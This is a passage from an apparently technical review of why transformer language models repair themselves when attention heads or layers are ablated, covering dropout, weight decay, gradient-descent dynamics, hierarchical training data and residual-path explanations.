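GPT-2 Small has the best-documented self-repair of any model, yet the GPT-2 row shows no systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers. Self-repair can therefore occur without this form of cancellation, whatever effect dropout has.

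### Why comparing families cannot settle the question

GPT-2 differs from the newer models in much more than dropout. It is older and mostly smaller, it has tied embeddings, and OpenAI trained it on far less text. The last difference alone might explain why its neighbouring layers do not cancel. Patrawala and colleagues examined saved copies of OLMo 7B from different points in training and found no consistent cancellation 5% of the way through. It first appeared at the 21% point, after about half a trillion tokens, and then spread to more layers. GPT-2's training set was about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly ten billion tokens, so training it on half a trillion tokens would have taken about fifty passes through that set.

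The amount of training text cannot explain why Phi lacks the cancellation, though, because Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens. Tied embeddings cannot explain it either, since the model's embeddings are untied in its configuration on Hugging Face. Model size is also an unlikely reason, because the smaller OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 2 2B both have the cancellation. Phi's training data might be the reason, as Microsoft relied heavily on filtered and synthetic text, but this is a guess. GPT-2 and Phi may well lack the cancellation for unrelated reasons.

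Seven model families are too few to separate the effects of the many differences between them. Comparing self-repair in GPT-2 Small and the Chinchilla-type model is no more reliable, because the studies also ablated different parts on different tasks.

### Models that differ only in dropout

Training the same model several times and changing only the dropout rate avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues did this for a different purpose, which was to test whether developers were right to have largely stopped using dropout in large language models. Developers had reasoned that a model is unlikely to overfit if it sees each text only once.

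Researchers trained BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model for a single pass through its data, at varying levels of dropout. They compared the models on text prediction, BLiMP (a test of grammar), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The models trained without dropout did better. Early dropout, which applies dropout only at the start of training, also gave worse results than no dropout.

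The remaining test, editing facts in the trained models, is more relevant to self-repair. MEND, which changes a model's weights using a processed version of the gradient for the new fact, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. Dropout made no difference to the success of ReFT, which modifies the model's internal vectors and leaves its weights unchanged.

Dropout could explain the MEND result if it spreads each fact over more parameters, so that an edit misses some of them. This would be passive redundancy, consistent with the experiments on small networks. However, a failed edit can have many other causes. The results show that dropout changes how these models store or use facts, but Liu and colleagues did not ablate any components, so the results cannot show whether later components compensate for missing ones.

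No published study appears to have measured self-repair in models that differ only in dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues came close with their layer-dropping experiments, but they measured only how well the finished models tolerated skipped layers.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training a small model such as Pythia-160M at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with several random starting points for each rate to show how much self-repair varies by chance. Residual dropout and attention dropout should have separate sets of runs because they disturb a head so differently. Another set that drops whole heads would show how much self-repair can develop when training rewards it directly. Training each version with and without tied embeddings would test the rival explanation for GPT-2's copy suppression.

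The researchers would then switch dropout off, ablate single heads in every model and apply Rushing and Nanda's measure. Rushing and Nanda also split the repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLP layers and the effect of the final normalisation. This split, together with each later component's direct effect before the ablation, would show whether dropout had changed the form of the repair, even if the total stayed the same. For instance, later components might actively compensate for the lost head in models trained with dropout, but only stop erasing its output in models trained without it.

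The Pythia models were trained without dropout and still show self-repair, so dropout is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, repair should be close to zero in models trained without dropout and increase with the dropout rate. More plausibly, all the models repair themselves, and those trained with dropout do so somewhat more.

Dropout could distort the comparison in two ways. It makes models slightly worse at predicting text, so researchers should compare models with the same loss as well as models with the same amount of training. It may also spread a job over more heads, leaving each with a smaller direct effect. Self-repair measured in logits would then shrink even if the model had become more robust, because there would be less to repair and the measure counts passive redundancy as zero. Comparing heads with similar direct effects would control for the smaller effects, and recording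 how much each ablation harms the model's predictions would reveal the redundancy.

The same models could test whether dropout prevents neighbouring layers from cancelling, but only if they were trained for long enough. The standard Pythia run covers about 300 billion tokens, and in OLMo 7B the cancellation did not appear until about 500 billion tokens. An experiment that stopped earlier might show no cancellation at any dropout rate.

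## Redundancy that gradient descent could favour without dropout

If self-repair develops without dropout, something in ordinary gradient descent must produce it. At each step, an optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of text. Several features of this process could spread one function over several components, but most of them lead only to passive redundancy, which does not by itself explain active compensation.

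### Heads that models can do without

Pruning studies, in which researchers delete parts of a trained model to make it smaller, gave early evidence of redundancy. *INCRT* (2026) cites several. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 attention heads in a translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. Michel and colleagues found that one head per layer was often enough in BERT. Sun and colleagues could remove up to half of the attention layers in Llama-2-70B with little loss in performance.

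Pruning results do not show whether a head is dispensable because other heads do the same job or because it did very little in the first place. They also do not show whether the remaining heads changed their output after the pruning. The older results come from translation models and BERT, which were normally trained with dropout, so they cannot show what gradient descent does without dropout.

Some of the overlap may come from the design of attention. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that heads became less redundant in a design where each head subtracts one attention pattern from another. Giving a standard model fewer, wider heads did not reduce redundancy, so heads don't seem to overlap merely because a model has too many of them.

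### Learning the same job in parallel

Components A and B from the dropout example have outputs $a$ and $b$ that should add up to 1. If neither component receives the other's output, both get the same error signal, $r = 1 - a - b$, so both grow until the error is gone. Any split that adds up to 1 gives the same loss, and the starting values determine which split training reaches.

An attention head writes to the residual stream through two matrices in succession, one that picks out information from a token and one that turns it into an output. The simplest model of a head is therefore a product of two weights. If the two weights are equal, the loss is half the squared error, and the steps are small, then

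$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2ar, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2br$$

Both components grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio never changes. If A starts at 0.02 and B at 0.01, they end at 0.67 and 0.33.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice analysed networks in which parallel paths feed one output in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022). How much each path contributes depends heavily on how many weights it multiplies together. With one weight per path, training preserves the difference between the paths' contributions rather than their ratio, so two paths that start 0.01 apart end almost equal, at 0.505 and 0.495. With three weights per path, the same starting values lead to about 0.88 and 0.12, and when the paths are very deep, one provides nearly all of the output. A real attention head also has to learn where to attend, which adds more weights to the product, so heads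 may end up closer to the unequal case.

Parallel components also learn faster, which gives redundancy a benefit during training that is unrelated to robustness. In the two-weight model, eight components that each start at 0.01 together reach half the target in about 53% of the time that one such component needs, because their sum starts eight times higher.

Something similar happens in a small transformer. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model without dropout. Each input showed two labelled images, then a third image from one of the same two classes, and the model had to give the third image's label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model had to look up the answer in the input. It learned to do this with induction heads in its second layer and reached 99.99% accuracy.

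All eight heads in that layer attended to the correct label to some degree. The strongest, Head 3, reached about 98% accuracy without the other seven. But the other seven also reached about 98% without Head 3, and ablating any one of them made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then trained the model again with only one of the eight heads active throughout. Whichever head they chose, the model still learned the task, but somewhat later. They conclude that the network uses its spare heads to learn faster, even though one would be enough.

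This is good evidence that redundancy develops without dropout, but the redundancy is passive. All eight heads are in the last layer, so none can respond when another is missing. The model could also have lost a good deal of confidence in the right label without losing accuracy, which measures only whether that label scored highest.

Parallel learning does not produce compensation in a simple example where B comes later and can read A. Suppose A writes $a$ and B writes $b + wx$, where $x$ is whatever A wrote and $a$, $b$ and $w$ are single trainable weights that all start at zero. As long as the output is below 1, raising any of the weights lowers the error, so all three grow. They end at $a = 0.48$, $b = 0.47$ and $w = 0.11$. Ablating A now lowers the output by 0.53, which is A's direct effect of 0.48 plus the 0.05 that B had added by reading A. Self-repair is therefore −0.05.

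When A and B learn in parallel, B therefore learns to amplify A, the opposite of compensating for it. The weight $w$ can become negative only if training includes cases where A contributes a lot and the output is too high.

Rohweder and colleagues measured whether heads receive similar gradients, as parallel learning would suggest. In small transformers, the lowest similarity between any two heads' gradients fell sharply at about the time self-repair appeared. This doesn't rule out parallel learning, because the minimum describes only the least similar pair, and two heads that shared a job could still have had nearly identical gradients.

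### What weight decay rewards

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its simplest form, this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) reports that GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2 all used a strength of 0.1.

A common argument is that penalising the squares of weights favours redundancy, because splitting a contribution between two weights reduces the total penalty. If one weight contributes 1, the penalty is 1, but if two weights contribute 0.5 each, it is 0.5. *Flag Varieties* (2026) proves a version of this for the query matrices that help determine where heads attend. If two such matrices must add up to a fixed total, the penalty is lowest when they are identical. The paper presents this as a toy model, and nothing in a transformer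 holds the total fixed.

The argument fails when a component's contribution is a product of weights. With two weights, the L2 penalty for a contribution $c$ is smallest when each weight is $\sqrt{c}$, which gives a penalty of $2c$. One component that contributes 1 has a penalty of 2, and two that contribute 0.5 each have a penalty of 1 apiece, so splitting the contribution doesn't change the total. With three weights, the smallest penalty is $3c^{2/3}$, and splitting raises the total from 3 to about 3.8.

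Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, prove the general rule that $D$ weights with product $c$ have a minimum weight-decay penalty of $Dc^{2/D}$. They use it to remove redundancy by replacing each weight in a network with a product of several and training with weight decay, which makes many of the products zero. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) finds that weight decay similarly favours solutions with few active neurons in ordinary networks, where a neuron's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights.

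The two-weight case applies to attention heads because a head writes its output through two multiplied matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues show that weight decay on two such matrices comes to penalise the total strength of the separate signals that their product carries. Dividing a signal equally between two heads leaves that total unchanged. In the model of parallel learning, weight decay also leaves the ratio between the components unchanged. With a weight decay strength of 0.1, components that start at 0.02 and 0.01 end at 0.6 and 0.3, both 10% smaller than without weight decay.

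This neutrality disappears if one component can do the same job with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) considers several circuits (groups of components that carry out one computation) that give identical outputs on the training data but need weights of different sizes. Suppose one circuit is more efficient and needs weights half as large as another's for the same output. If each circuit's output is proportional to the scale of its weights, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit produces 80% of the output and the other produces 20%. If the output grows with the square of that scale or faster, as it does when weights multiply, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit produces all of the output.

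Trained heads overlap more than chance would predict. *Flag Varieties* measured how much the query matrices of heads in the same layer read from the same directions of the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.188 in GPT-2 Small, where random directions would give 0.083, and 0.100 in Llama-3.2-1B, where they would give 0.031. GPT-2 Small matched the random figure before training, so training must have created the overlap. But the study did not compare models with and without weight decay, and heads that read from the same directions may still write quite different things.

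Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of a backup component that does nothing while the model is intact, because no gradient from the loss counteracts it. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight falls to about 5% of its original size in 100,000 steps. A component that also does useful work in the intact model avoids this, because shrinking its weights would raise the loss. GPT-2 Small's backup heads are an example, since they contribute even when no head is missing.

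### Flat minima

Gradient descent can also favour redundancy through the size of its steps. Near a solution, the loss forms a valley, and its sharpness is how steeply the sides curve upward. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle in a valley whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. It keeps overshooting the bottom until it reaches a flatter place.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that the loss can be flatter around a minimum where parallel paths share a job. They study the same kind of paths as Shi and colleagues, whose analysis assumed very small steps. When each path multiplies three weights, a single path that does the whole job has a sharpness of 3, and two equal paths have a sharpness of about 2.38. A step size between 0.67 and 0.84 is therefore too large for gradient descent to settle on the single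 path but small enough for it to settle on the equal split.

The table compares one component that contributes 1 with two that contribute 0.5 each. The second column shows the shares that very small steps produce.

| Weights multiplied in each component | Final shares from starts of 0.02 and 0.01 | Weight penalty: one component → two halves | Sharpness: one component → two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
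| 1 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 3 → 3.8 | 3 → 2.4 |

Weight decay and large steps have opposite effects on redundancy when there are three weights, but neither favours or discourages it when there are two, and the starting values determine the outcome.

In Kim and Lee's simulations, one path first came to produce most of the output, as it does with small steps. Then the output began to oscillate around its target, and the oscillations gradually increased the other path's share. The same thing happened in a small nonlinear network. Kim and Lee have not yet extended the analysis to attention heads.

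Flatness concerns small changes to the weights, and an ablation is a very large one. Because neither path takes the other's output as input, large gradient steps can explain why several components do the same job, but not why one of them would do more after another is ablated.

### The "natural dropout" conjecture

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components. This mechanism is different because it could produce active compensation, as dropout can. Its plausibility depends on how large and frequent the failures are.

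Every update disturbs every component a little. If each component's output fluctuates independently around its usual value by a fraction $s$, the dropout formula for two components applies with $L = s^2$. Fluctuations of 3% give an $L$ of 0.0009, compared with 0.11 for a dropout rate of 0.1. Sharing the job would lower the expected error by about 0.00045, and even a perfect backup could not lower it by more than 0.0009. To match that dropout rate, the fluctuations would have to be about 33%. Assuming independence also favours the conjecture, since gradient descent adjusts all the components together to reduce a common error.

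Ordinary jitter is therefore too weak to favour redundancy, so the conjecture can hold only if components sometimes fail outright. A component that fails completely at one step in a thousand acts like one with a dropout rate of 0.001, so a backup reduces the squared error by about 0.001 on average. That is a hundredth of the error that dropout at a rate of 0.1 causes when a component has no backup. Between failures, weight decay would keep shrinking any part of the backup that had no other use.

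Gradient descent can, in principle, destroy a component. Kim and Lee give an update rule for a single path that multiplies several equal weights. With three weights of 0.835, the path contributes 0.58 towards a target of 1. At a step size of 1.3, nearly twice the stable limit, the first update overshoots and raises the contribution to 1.79. The second overcorrects and lowers it to −0.03, leaving the component with almost no contribution.

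Kim and Lee expect this danger to be greatest early in training, while one path is taking over. They suggest that avoiding it may be one reason learning-rate warm-up, which starts with small steps and gradually increases them, helps. Developers of large language models routinely use warm-up, which makes such failures less likely. The example also comes from a linear model, and it does not show how often, if ever, a head or layer in a language model breaks this way.

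Real damage would also last longer than dropout, because a broken component stays broken until training repairs it, while a dropped unit is back at the next step. Other components keep learning in the meantime and may take over the broken component's function permanently. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found this in a network with two paths. When one path had a temporary deficit early in training, the other learned more of the task, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. This moves a function from one component to another but doesn't create a backup that becomes active when a component fails.

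In an indirect test, Rohweder and colleagues trained identical transformers on two kinds of artificial data, one hierarchical and one not. Self-repair between heads appeared in the models trained on hierarchical data and was close to zero in the others. If failures during training were enough to cause self-repair, both groups should have developed it, since they had the same architecture and training procedure.

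The two kinds of data might have led to different numbers of failures, which Rohweder and colleagues did not count. When they ablated whole layers, as McGrath and colleagues had done, the difference between the two groups was much weaker and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the result for heads makes it unlikely that the optimiser produces self-repair regardless of the training data.

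Researchers could test this more directly by saving a model after each of many consecutive updates and running every copy on the same prompts. If the direct effects of heads and layers almost never dropped sharply from one copy to the next, the model would have almost no natural dropout to learn from. If they did drop, researchers could check whether the components that later acted as backups were the ones that had grown during those failures.

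### Superposition

McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible cause, but don't describe how it would work. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so writing one feature also writes a little of others.

Superposition could lead to self-repair if later components learned to cancel this spillover. Suppose a head writes a feature that overlaps with the direction for "baseball", so the head always adds 0.2 to that word's logit. On most texts this is a mistake, and a later component learns to subtract 0.2 whenever it detects the head's output. On a text where "baseball" is correct, the head still has a direct effect of 0.2. Ablating the head removes both the spillover and the subtraction, so the logit doesn't change. The measured self-repair is 0.2, although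 the later component never learned to support "baseball".

This is removed erasure, and the subtraction is useful in the intact model. This mechanism could also help explain why repair varies so much from token to token, since the amount of spillover depends on which features overlap. But the example is hypothetical. To test it, researchers would have to check whether repair is stronger where features overlap more.

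Superposition also makes duplication less likely. The experiments with dropout in small networks suggested that a model with more features than dimensions has little room for copies. So if superposition contributes to self-repair, it probably does so through cancellation rather than through spare copies of heads.

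## Training data that offer the same evidence by several routes

A newspaper report on a football match gives several clues to its subject. The headline names a team, one paragraph describes a goal and another quotes the manager, so a reader who missed any one of these could still guess what kind of word comes next. Rohweder and colleagues argue that this redundancy in text leads to the Hydra effect. In their account, different components of a model learn to detect different clues to the same hidden fact, so a prediction survives the loss of one component.

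They explain induction heads and function vectors in the same way. Function vectors are compact internal summaries of a task that a model has inferred from examples.

### Adding up the evidence

Rohweder and colleagues treat text as the product of hidden variables at two levels. A global variable, such as the topic of a document, influences local variables, such as the topic of each paragraph, and the words depend on both. Given the global topic, the paragraphs are independent of one another, so each provides separate evidence about it. The model never sees the global topic and has to infer it. For a possible topic $z$ and stretches of text $x_1$ to $x_m$, they show that

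$$\log p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_i e_i(z) - \log p(x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

Here $e_i(z)$ is the logarithm of the probability of stretch $i$ if the topic were $z$, averaged over the local topics it might have. The last term is the same for every topic, so it cancels when we compare two topics.

Suppose a document is equally likely to be about sport or business. In a sport document, 80% of the paragraphs describe matches and 20% discuss money. In a business document, the proportions are reversed. The word "goal" appears in 11% of paragraphs about matches and 1% of paragraphs about money. It therefore appears in 9% of paragraphs in sport documents (0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 1%) and 3% of paragraphs in business documents. Each paragraph containing "goal" triples the odds that the document is about sport, which adds 1.1 to the natural logarithm of those odds.

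Now suppose the next word is "coach" with probability 20% in a sport document and 2% in a business document:

| Paragraphs containing "goal" | Log-odds of sport | Probability of sport | Probability of "coach" | Gain in log-probability of "coach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 11.0% | |
| 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 15.5% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90% | 18.2% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 96% | 19.4% | 0.06 |

Each such paragraph raises the log-odds by the same amount but improves the prediction less than the one before. If a model that uses three of them loses access to one, its prediction worsens by only 0.06, although that paragraph alone would have improved the prediction by 0.34. If a different head processed each paragraph, ablating one head would do little harm.

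### From separate evidence to separate heads

The formula describes what an ideal predictor computes, and a transformer could compute it without dividing the work between heads. A single head could attend evenly to all three paragraphs and collect all the evidence, and ablating that head would remove all of it.

Heads learn to pool evidence in this way. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to work out the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself. The models formed induction heads that use statistics on pairs of neighbouring tokens from the whole context.

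Rohweder and colleagues assume that the gradients for different pieces of evidence are nearly perpendicular, so an update that improves the model's reading of one paragraph hardly affects its reading of the others. They prove that learning then splits into almost independent parts, and they conclude that this favours specialised components. But the assumption only makes specialisation easier, and one head could still read all the evidence.

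An earlier version of their paper assumed instead that gradient descent tends to share predictive power evenly among parallel components. They acknowledged that nobody had proved this for transformers, and the models of parallel learning in the previous section suggest that equal sharing depends on the step size and on how many weights each component multiplies. The current version no longer needs equal sharing, and its components specialise in different evidence instead of carrying the same information.

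There is some evidence that different heads in real language models attend to different parts of the prompt. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines prompts that name a person and ask which sport they play. Some heads attend mostly to the name, others attend mostly to the words that specify the relation ("plays the sport of"), and mixed heads attend to both. Their contributions add up on the correct answer. The heads that attend to the name retrieve facts about the person even when the prompt asks for something else. This suggests that they work independently of what the other heads contribute, which would make the overlap passive redundancy rather than active compensation.

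However, the two routes are not fully separate. When the mixed heads attend to the words for the relation, their output often favours the correct answer over other sports, because information about the person has already spread to those words. The theory assumes that the pieces of evidence come from separate parts of the text, but attention mixes them as soon as the model starts processing it.

Redundant data do not guarantee a redundant model. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) considers images that contain several features, any of which is enough to identify the object. Ten independently trained image classifiers recognised cars in different ways. A network that has learned one sufficient feature has little error left from which to learn the others. Redundant data may still explain self-repair in language models, because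 clues in text are usually weak. If no single paragraph settles the topic, using another one still lowers the loss.

### Training with and without a shared topic

Rohweder and colleagues designed their comparison of hierarchical and flat data to test this theory, and it also counted against the "natural dropout" conjecture. They trained ten pairs of small transformers with six layers and eight heads per layer. The two models in a pair shared a random seed, and their data had similar surface statistics.

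Each hierarchical sequence had one of four global topics and contained 16 segments of eight tokens. Each segment had one of 16 local topics, and its first six tokens were clues to that topic. The seventh token was a marker, and the eighth depended on both topics, with a weight of 0.8 on the global one. Since each global topic favoured different local topics, a model could predict the eighth token better by combining clues from many segments. The flat sequences had the same segments but no global topic, so earlier segments did not help predict later ones.

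The researchers kept only versions of the hierarchical data in which earlier segments reduced uncertainty about the eighth token by at least 0.08 nats (about 0.12 bits). Each model trained for 5,000 steps, or about 41 million tokens.

For single heads, the hierarchical models had higher Hydra scores than the models they were paired with. The effect size was $d = 1.82$, meaning that the average difference within a pair was 1.82 times the standard deviation of those differences. With ten pairs, this gives a *t* statistic of about 5.8, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

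The result for whole layers, which did not survive correction for the number of tests, is awkward for a theory of the Hydra effect, because McGrath and colleagues discovered the effect by removing whole attention layers. One possible reason for the result is that removing a layer removes eight heads, which might have read different evidence. But the Chinchilla-type model made up for much of the loss after whole-layer ablations.

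### What the score counts

The score in these experiments differs from Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair. Rohweder and colleagues set a component's output to zero, read the logit of the correct token from the residual stream at a later layer, and subtract the logit's value in the intact model. They average the difference over texts, then report the highest average among all pairs of an ablated component and a later component.

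Because the residual stream is a running total, the reading includes the loss of the ablated component's own contribution. Partial repair therefore gets a negative score:

| Ablated head's direct effect | Change in later components | Self-repair (Rushing and Nanda) | Score (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| +1 | +1.2 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

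The 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues reported corresponds to the second row, and on this score it would be evidence against a Hydra effect. The last row shows a head that normally lowers the correct token's logit, so ablating it gives a high score even if nothing later in the model responds. The higher scores with hierarchical data could therefore come from compensation that exceeds the loss, or from heads that lower the correct token's logit more strongly. Taking the maximum makes this ambiguity worse, because a single unusual head can determine a model's score.

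Zero ablation can also raise a logit by changing the scale of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda show this for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where no later attention or MLP layer can respond. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. For another head in that layer, zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor on all of the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, while resample ablation reduced it on about 91% of them.

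Rohweder and colleagues' formula leaves out the final normalisation, which avoids this problem. But every layer in their small models also normalises its input, so zeroing one component can make later layers respond more strongly to what remains.

### A grammar, n-grams and natural text

Rohweder and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 17 million parameters and 16 layers, on 10 billion tokens of artificial text. They trained one on text from an n-gram process, in which each token depends on the few tokens before it, and the other on text from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences. In the grammar's text, each document also has its own ordering of the lists of subjects, verbs and objects, and words near the top of a list are much more common than those further down. A model can therefore predict words better once it has inferred the document's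 ordering.

They compared the grammar model and the n-gram model with saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text. The grammar model developed the Hydra effect, induction heads and function vectors, as OLMo-1B did, but the n-gram model did not. The earlier version of the paper describes an abrupt onset, with each measure jumping from near zero to near its maximum during training. It suggests that the onset is abrupt because a model has to estimate the local topics before it can combine them into an estimate of the global one.

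OLMo-1B is roughly 60 times as large as the other two models and splits text into tokens differently, so it is a reference point rather than a control. Its similarity to the grammar model is consistent with a common cause in the data, but doesn't identify one. Rohweder and colleagues also point out that the three models' loss curves had comparable shapes. This is weak evidence that the models had learned the same amount, because the lowest achievable loss differs between n-grams, the grammar and English.

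### A theorem that predicts too much repair

The theory's central theorem concerns two components that read separate evidence about the same global topic. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be their contributions, $r$ the contribution of everything else, and $\phi$ the function that turns the total into the logit of the correct token. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\mu_2 + r)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\phi(\mu_1 + \mu_2 + r)]$$

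In other words, ablating the first component does not lower the correct token's logit on average. This is a much stronger claim than saying that self-repair occurs, and if it held generally, it would conflict with the partial repair that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda measured. It would also be strange for training to produce many such components, since they could improve predictions only by lowering the logits of wrong tokens.

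The error lies in one step of the proof. Write $\nu$ for $\mu_2 + r$, the total without the first component. Adding that component changes the logit by approximately

$$\nabla\phi(\nu)\cdot\mu_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1^\top H\mu_1$$

The first term is what the component would add without diminishing returns. The second corrects for curvature, described by the matrix $H$, and Rohweder and colleagues assume that this correction is zero or negative on average. They then argue that the average of $\mu_1$, given the topic and the other contributions, is about zero, because the others already capture part of the same signal. That leaves only the correction, so the component appears to do harm.

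But capturing part of a signal doesn't remove the rest. If a document is about sport, its paragraphs favour sport on average, and independence means that this holds whatever the other paragraphs contain. The average log-evidence for the true topic over a rival is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is zero only when the paragraph is equally likely under both topics. Since the theory assumes that the text is informative, the divergence is positive.

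Suppose the first term averages 0.5 and the second −0.1. Ablation then lowers the logit by 0.4. If the first term were zero, ablation would instead raise the logit by 0.1. A head with a positive direct effect will normally have a positive first term, unless later layers completely cancel its contribution.

The theorem also keeps $\mu_2$ and $r$ fixed, so it leaves out cases where a later head reads the altered stream and changes its own contribution. The corrected proof establishes only diminishing returns, which don't guarantee self-repair. For example, two heads might each add 1 to a logit, followed by an MLP layer that adds 0.3 if it detects one of them and 0.4 if it detects both. Returns diminish because the first head raises the MLP's output by 0.3 and the second by only 0.1. But ablating one head lowers the logit from 2.4 to 1.3. This drop of 1.1 is larger than the head's direct effect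 of 1, so self-repair is −0.1.

If the MLP instead adds 0.3 with one head and only 0.1 with both, removing a head lowers the logit from 2.1 to 1.3, and self-repair is 0.2. Positive self-repair requires a later component that contributes less when there is more evidence. Training on text with overlapping clues might well favor such a component, since counting the same clue twice gives it too much weight, but the theorem doesn't show that training would produce one.

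### What the flat data left out

The experiment with ten pairs does not depend on the proof. Only the data differed within each pair, so the data caused the difference in the head-level score. It is less clear which property of the data was responsible.

Removing the global topic removed both the redundancy between segments and the task of inferring that topic from them. The flat models therefore had no reason to develop heads that carry this information between segments, and a model can't repair heads it never developed. The flat data still had one kind of redundancy, because the six clues in each segment all point to the same local topic. Their log-evidence adds up in the same way as evidence from separate segments, yet the flat models scored close to zero, so several clues to one hidden variable were not enough to produce the effect. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because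 it requires the clues to come through different local topics.

The n-gram model has the same weakness as a control, because earlier text adds no information beyond the last few tokens. The Markov chains that Edelman and colleagues used have no topics within topics, but each sequence has hidden probabilities for the model to infer, and induction heads formed. One hidden level is therefore enough, at least for induction heads. Rohweder and colleagues accept in the earlier version of their paper that hierarchy may be sufficient but not necessary.

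A better control would keep the task and the total evidence the same and change only the number of routes. One dataset could have a single segment that makes the true topic nine times as likely as its rival, and another could have two segments that each make it three times as likely. An ideal predictor would give the true topic a 90% probability in both cases. Researchers could then ablate heads by resampling and apply Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair. If redundancy in the data causes self-repair, models trained on the second dataset should show more of it. If both sets of models showed the same amount, the need to infer a topic would be the more likely cause.

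## Residual networks as collections of short paths

The design of a network, like the text it learns from, can offer a model several routes to the same prediction. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so information can go through a layer or around it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argue in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that such a network works more like a large collection of short paths than one long chain, and that many of these paths remain intact when a layer is missing.

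If residual networks behave like collections of short paths, their architecture makes them tolerant of damage, and no special feature of training is needed to explain it. That would be consistent with the finding of self-repair in a range of models, all of which are residual networks.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues studied residual networks for images, in which each block reads a running total and adds its output to it. Suppose for simplicity that each block only multiplies its input by a matrix, $F_1$, $F_2$ or $F_3$. Three blocks then turn an input $y_0$ into

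$$y_3 = (1+F_3)(1+F_2)(1+F_1)\,y_0$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms:

$$y_0 + F_1y_0 + F_2y_0 + F_3y_0 + F_2F_1y_0 + F_3F_1y_0 + F_3F_2y_0 + F_3F_2F_1y_0$$

Each term corresponds to a path from input to output that either passes through or skips each block. Deleting the second block removes every term that contains $F_2$ and leaves four of the eight: $y_0$, $F_1y_0$, $F_3y_0$ and $F_3F_1y_0$. A plain network without skip connections has only the term $F_3F_2F_1y_0$, so deleting any block breaks its single path.

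A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them go through exactly $k$ blocks. For three blocks, the numbers are 1, 3, 3 and 1. For 54 blocks there are about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths with an average length of 27 blocks. More than 95% of them go through between 19 and 35 blocks, and only one goes through all 54.

Deleting one of the three blocks removes half the paths, but how much the output changes depends on how much those paths contributed. If each block adds 0.1 times its input to the residual stream, an input of 1 becomes 1.331, and deleting one block leaves 1.21, or 91% of the original output. If each block adds a full copy of its input, deleting one reduces the output from 8 to 4.

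### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block residual network on CIFAR-10 and then deleted blocks one at a time without retraining. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, though deleting any of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest one. In a plain 15-layer network of the VGG type, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. A residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, gave results similar to those on CIFAR-10.

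Deleting more blocks increased the error gradually, as expected of an ensemble (a group of separate models whose predictions are averaged) that is losing members. With ten blocks gone, only about one path in a thousand remained, and the error was around 20%, far better than chance but about three times the intact network's 6.1%. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually as the order became more scrambled.

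The networks had not been trained with blocks missing. When Veit and colleagues repeated the single deletions on a network trained with blocks randomly dropped (stochastic depth), it was only slightly more resilient. The architecture seems to matter more than training with missing blocks, at least for the loss of one block.

### Short paths carry the gradient

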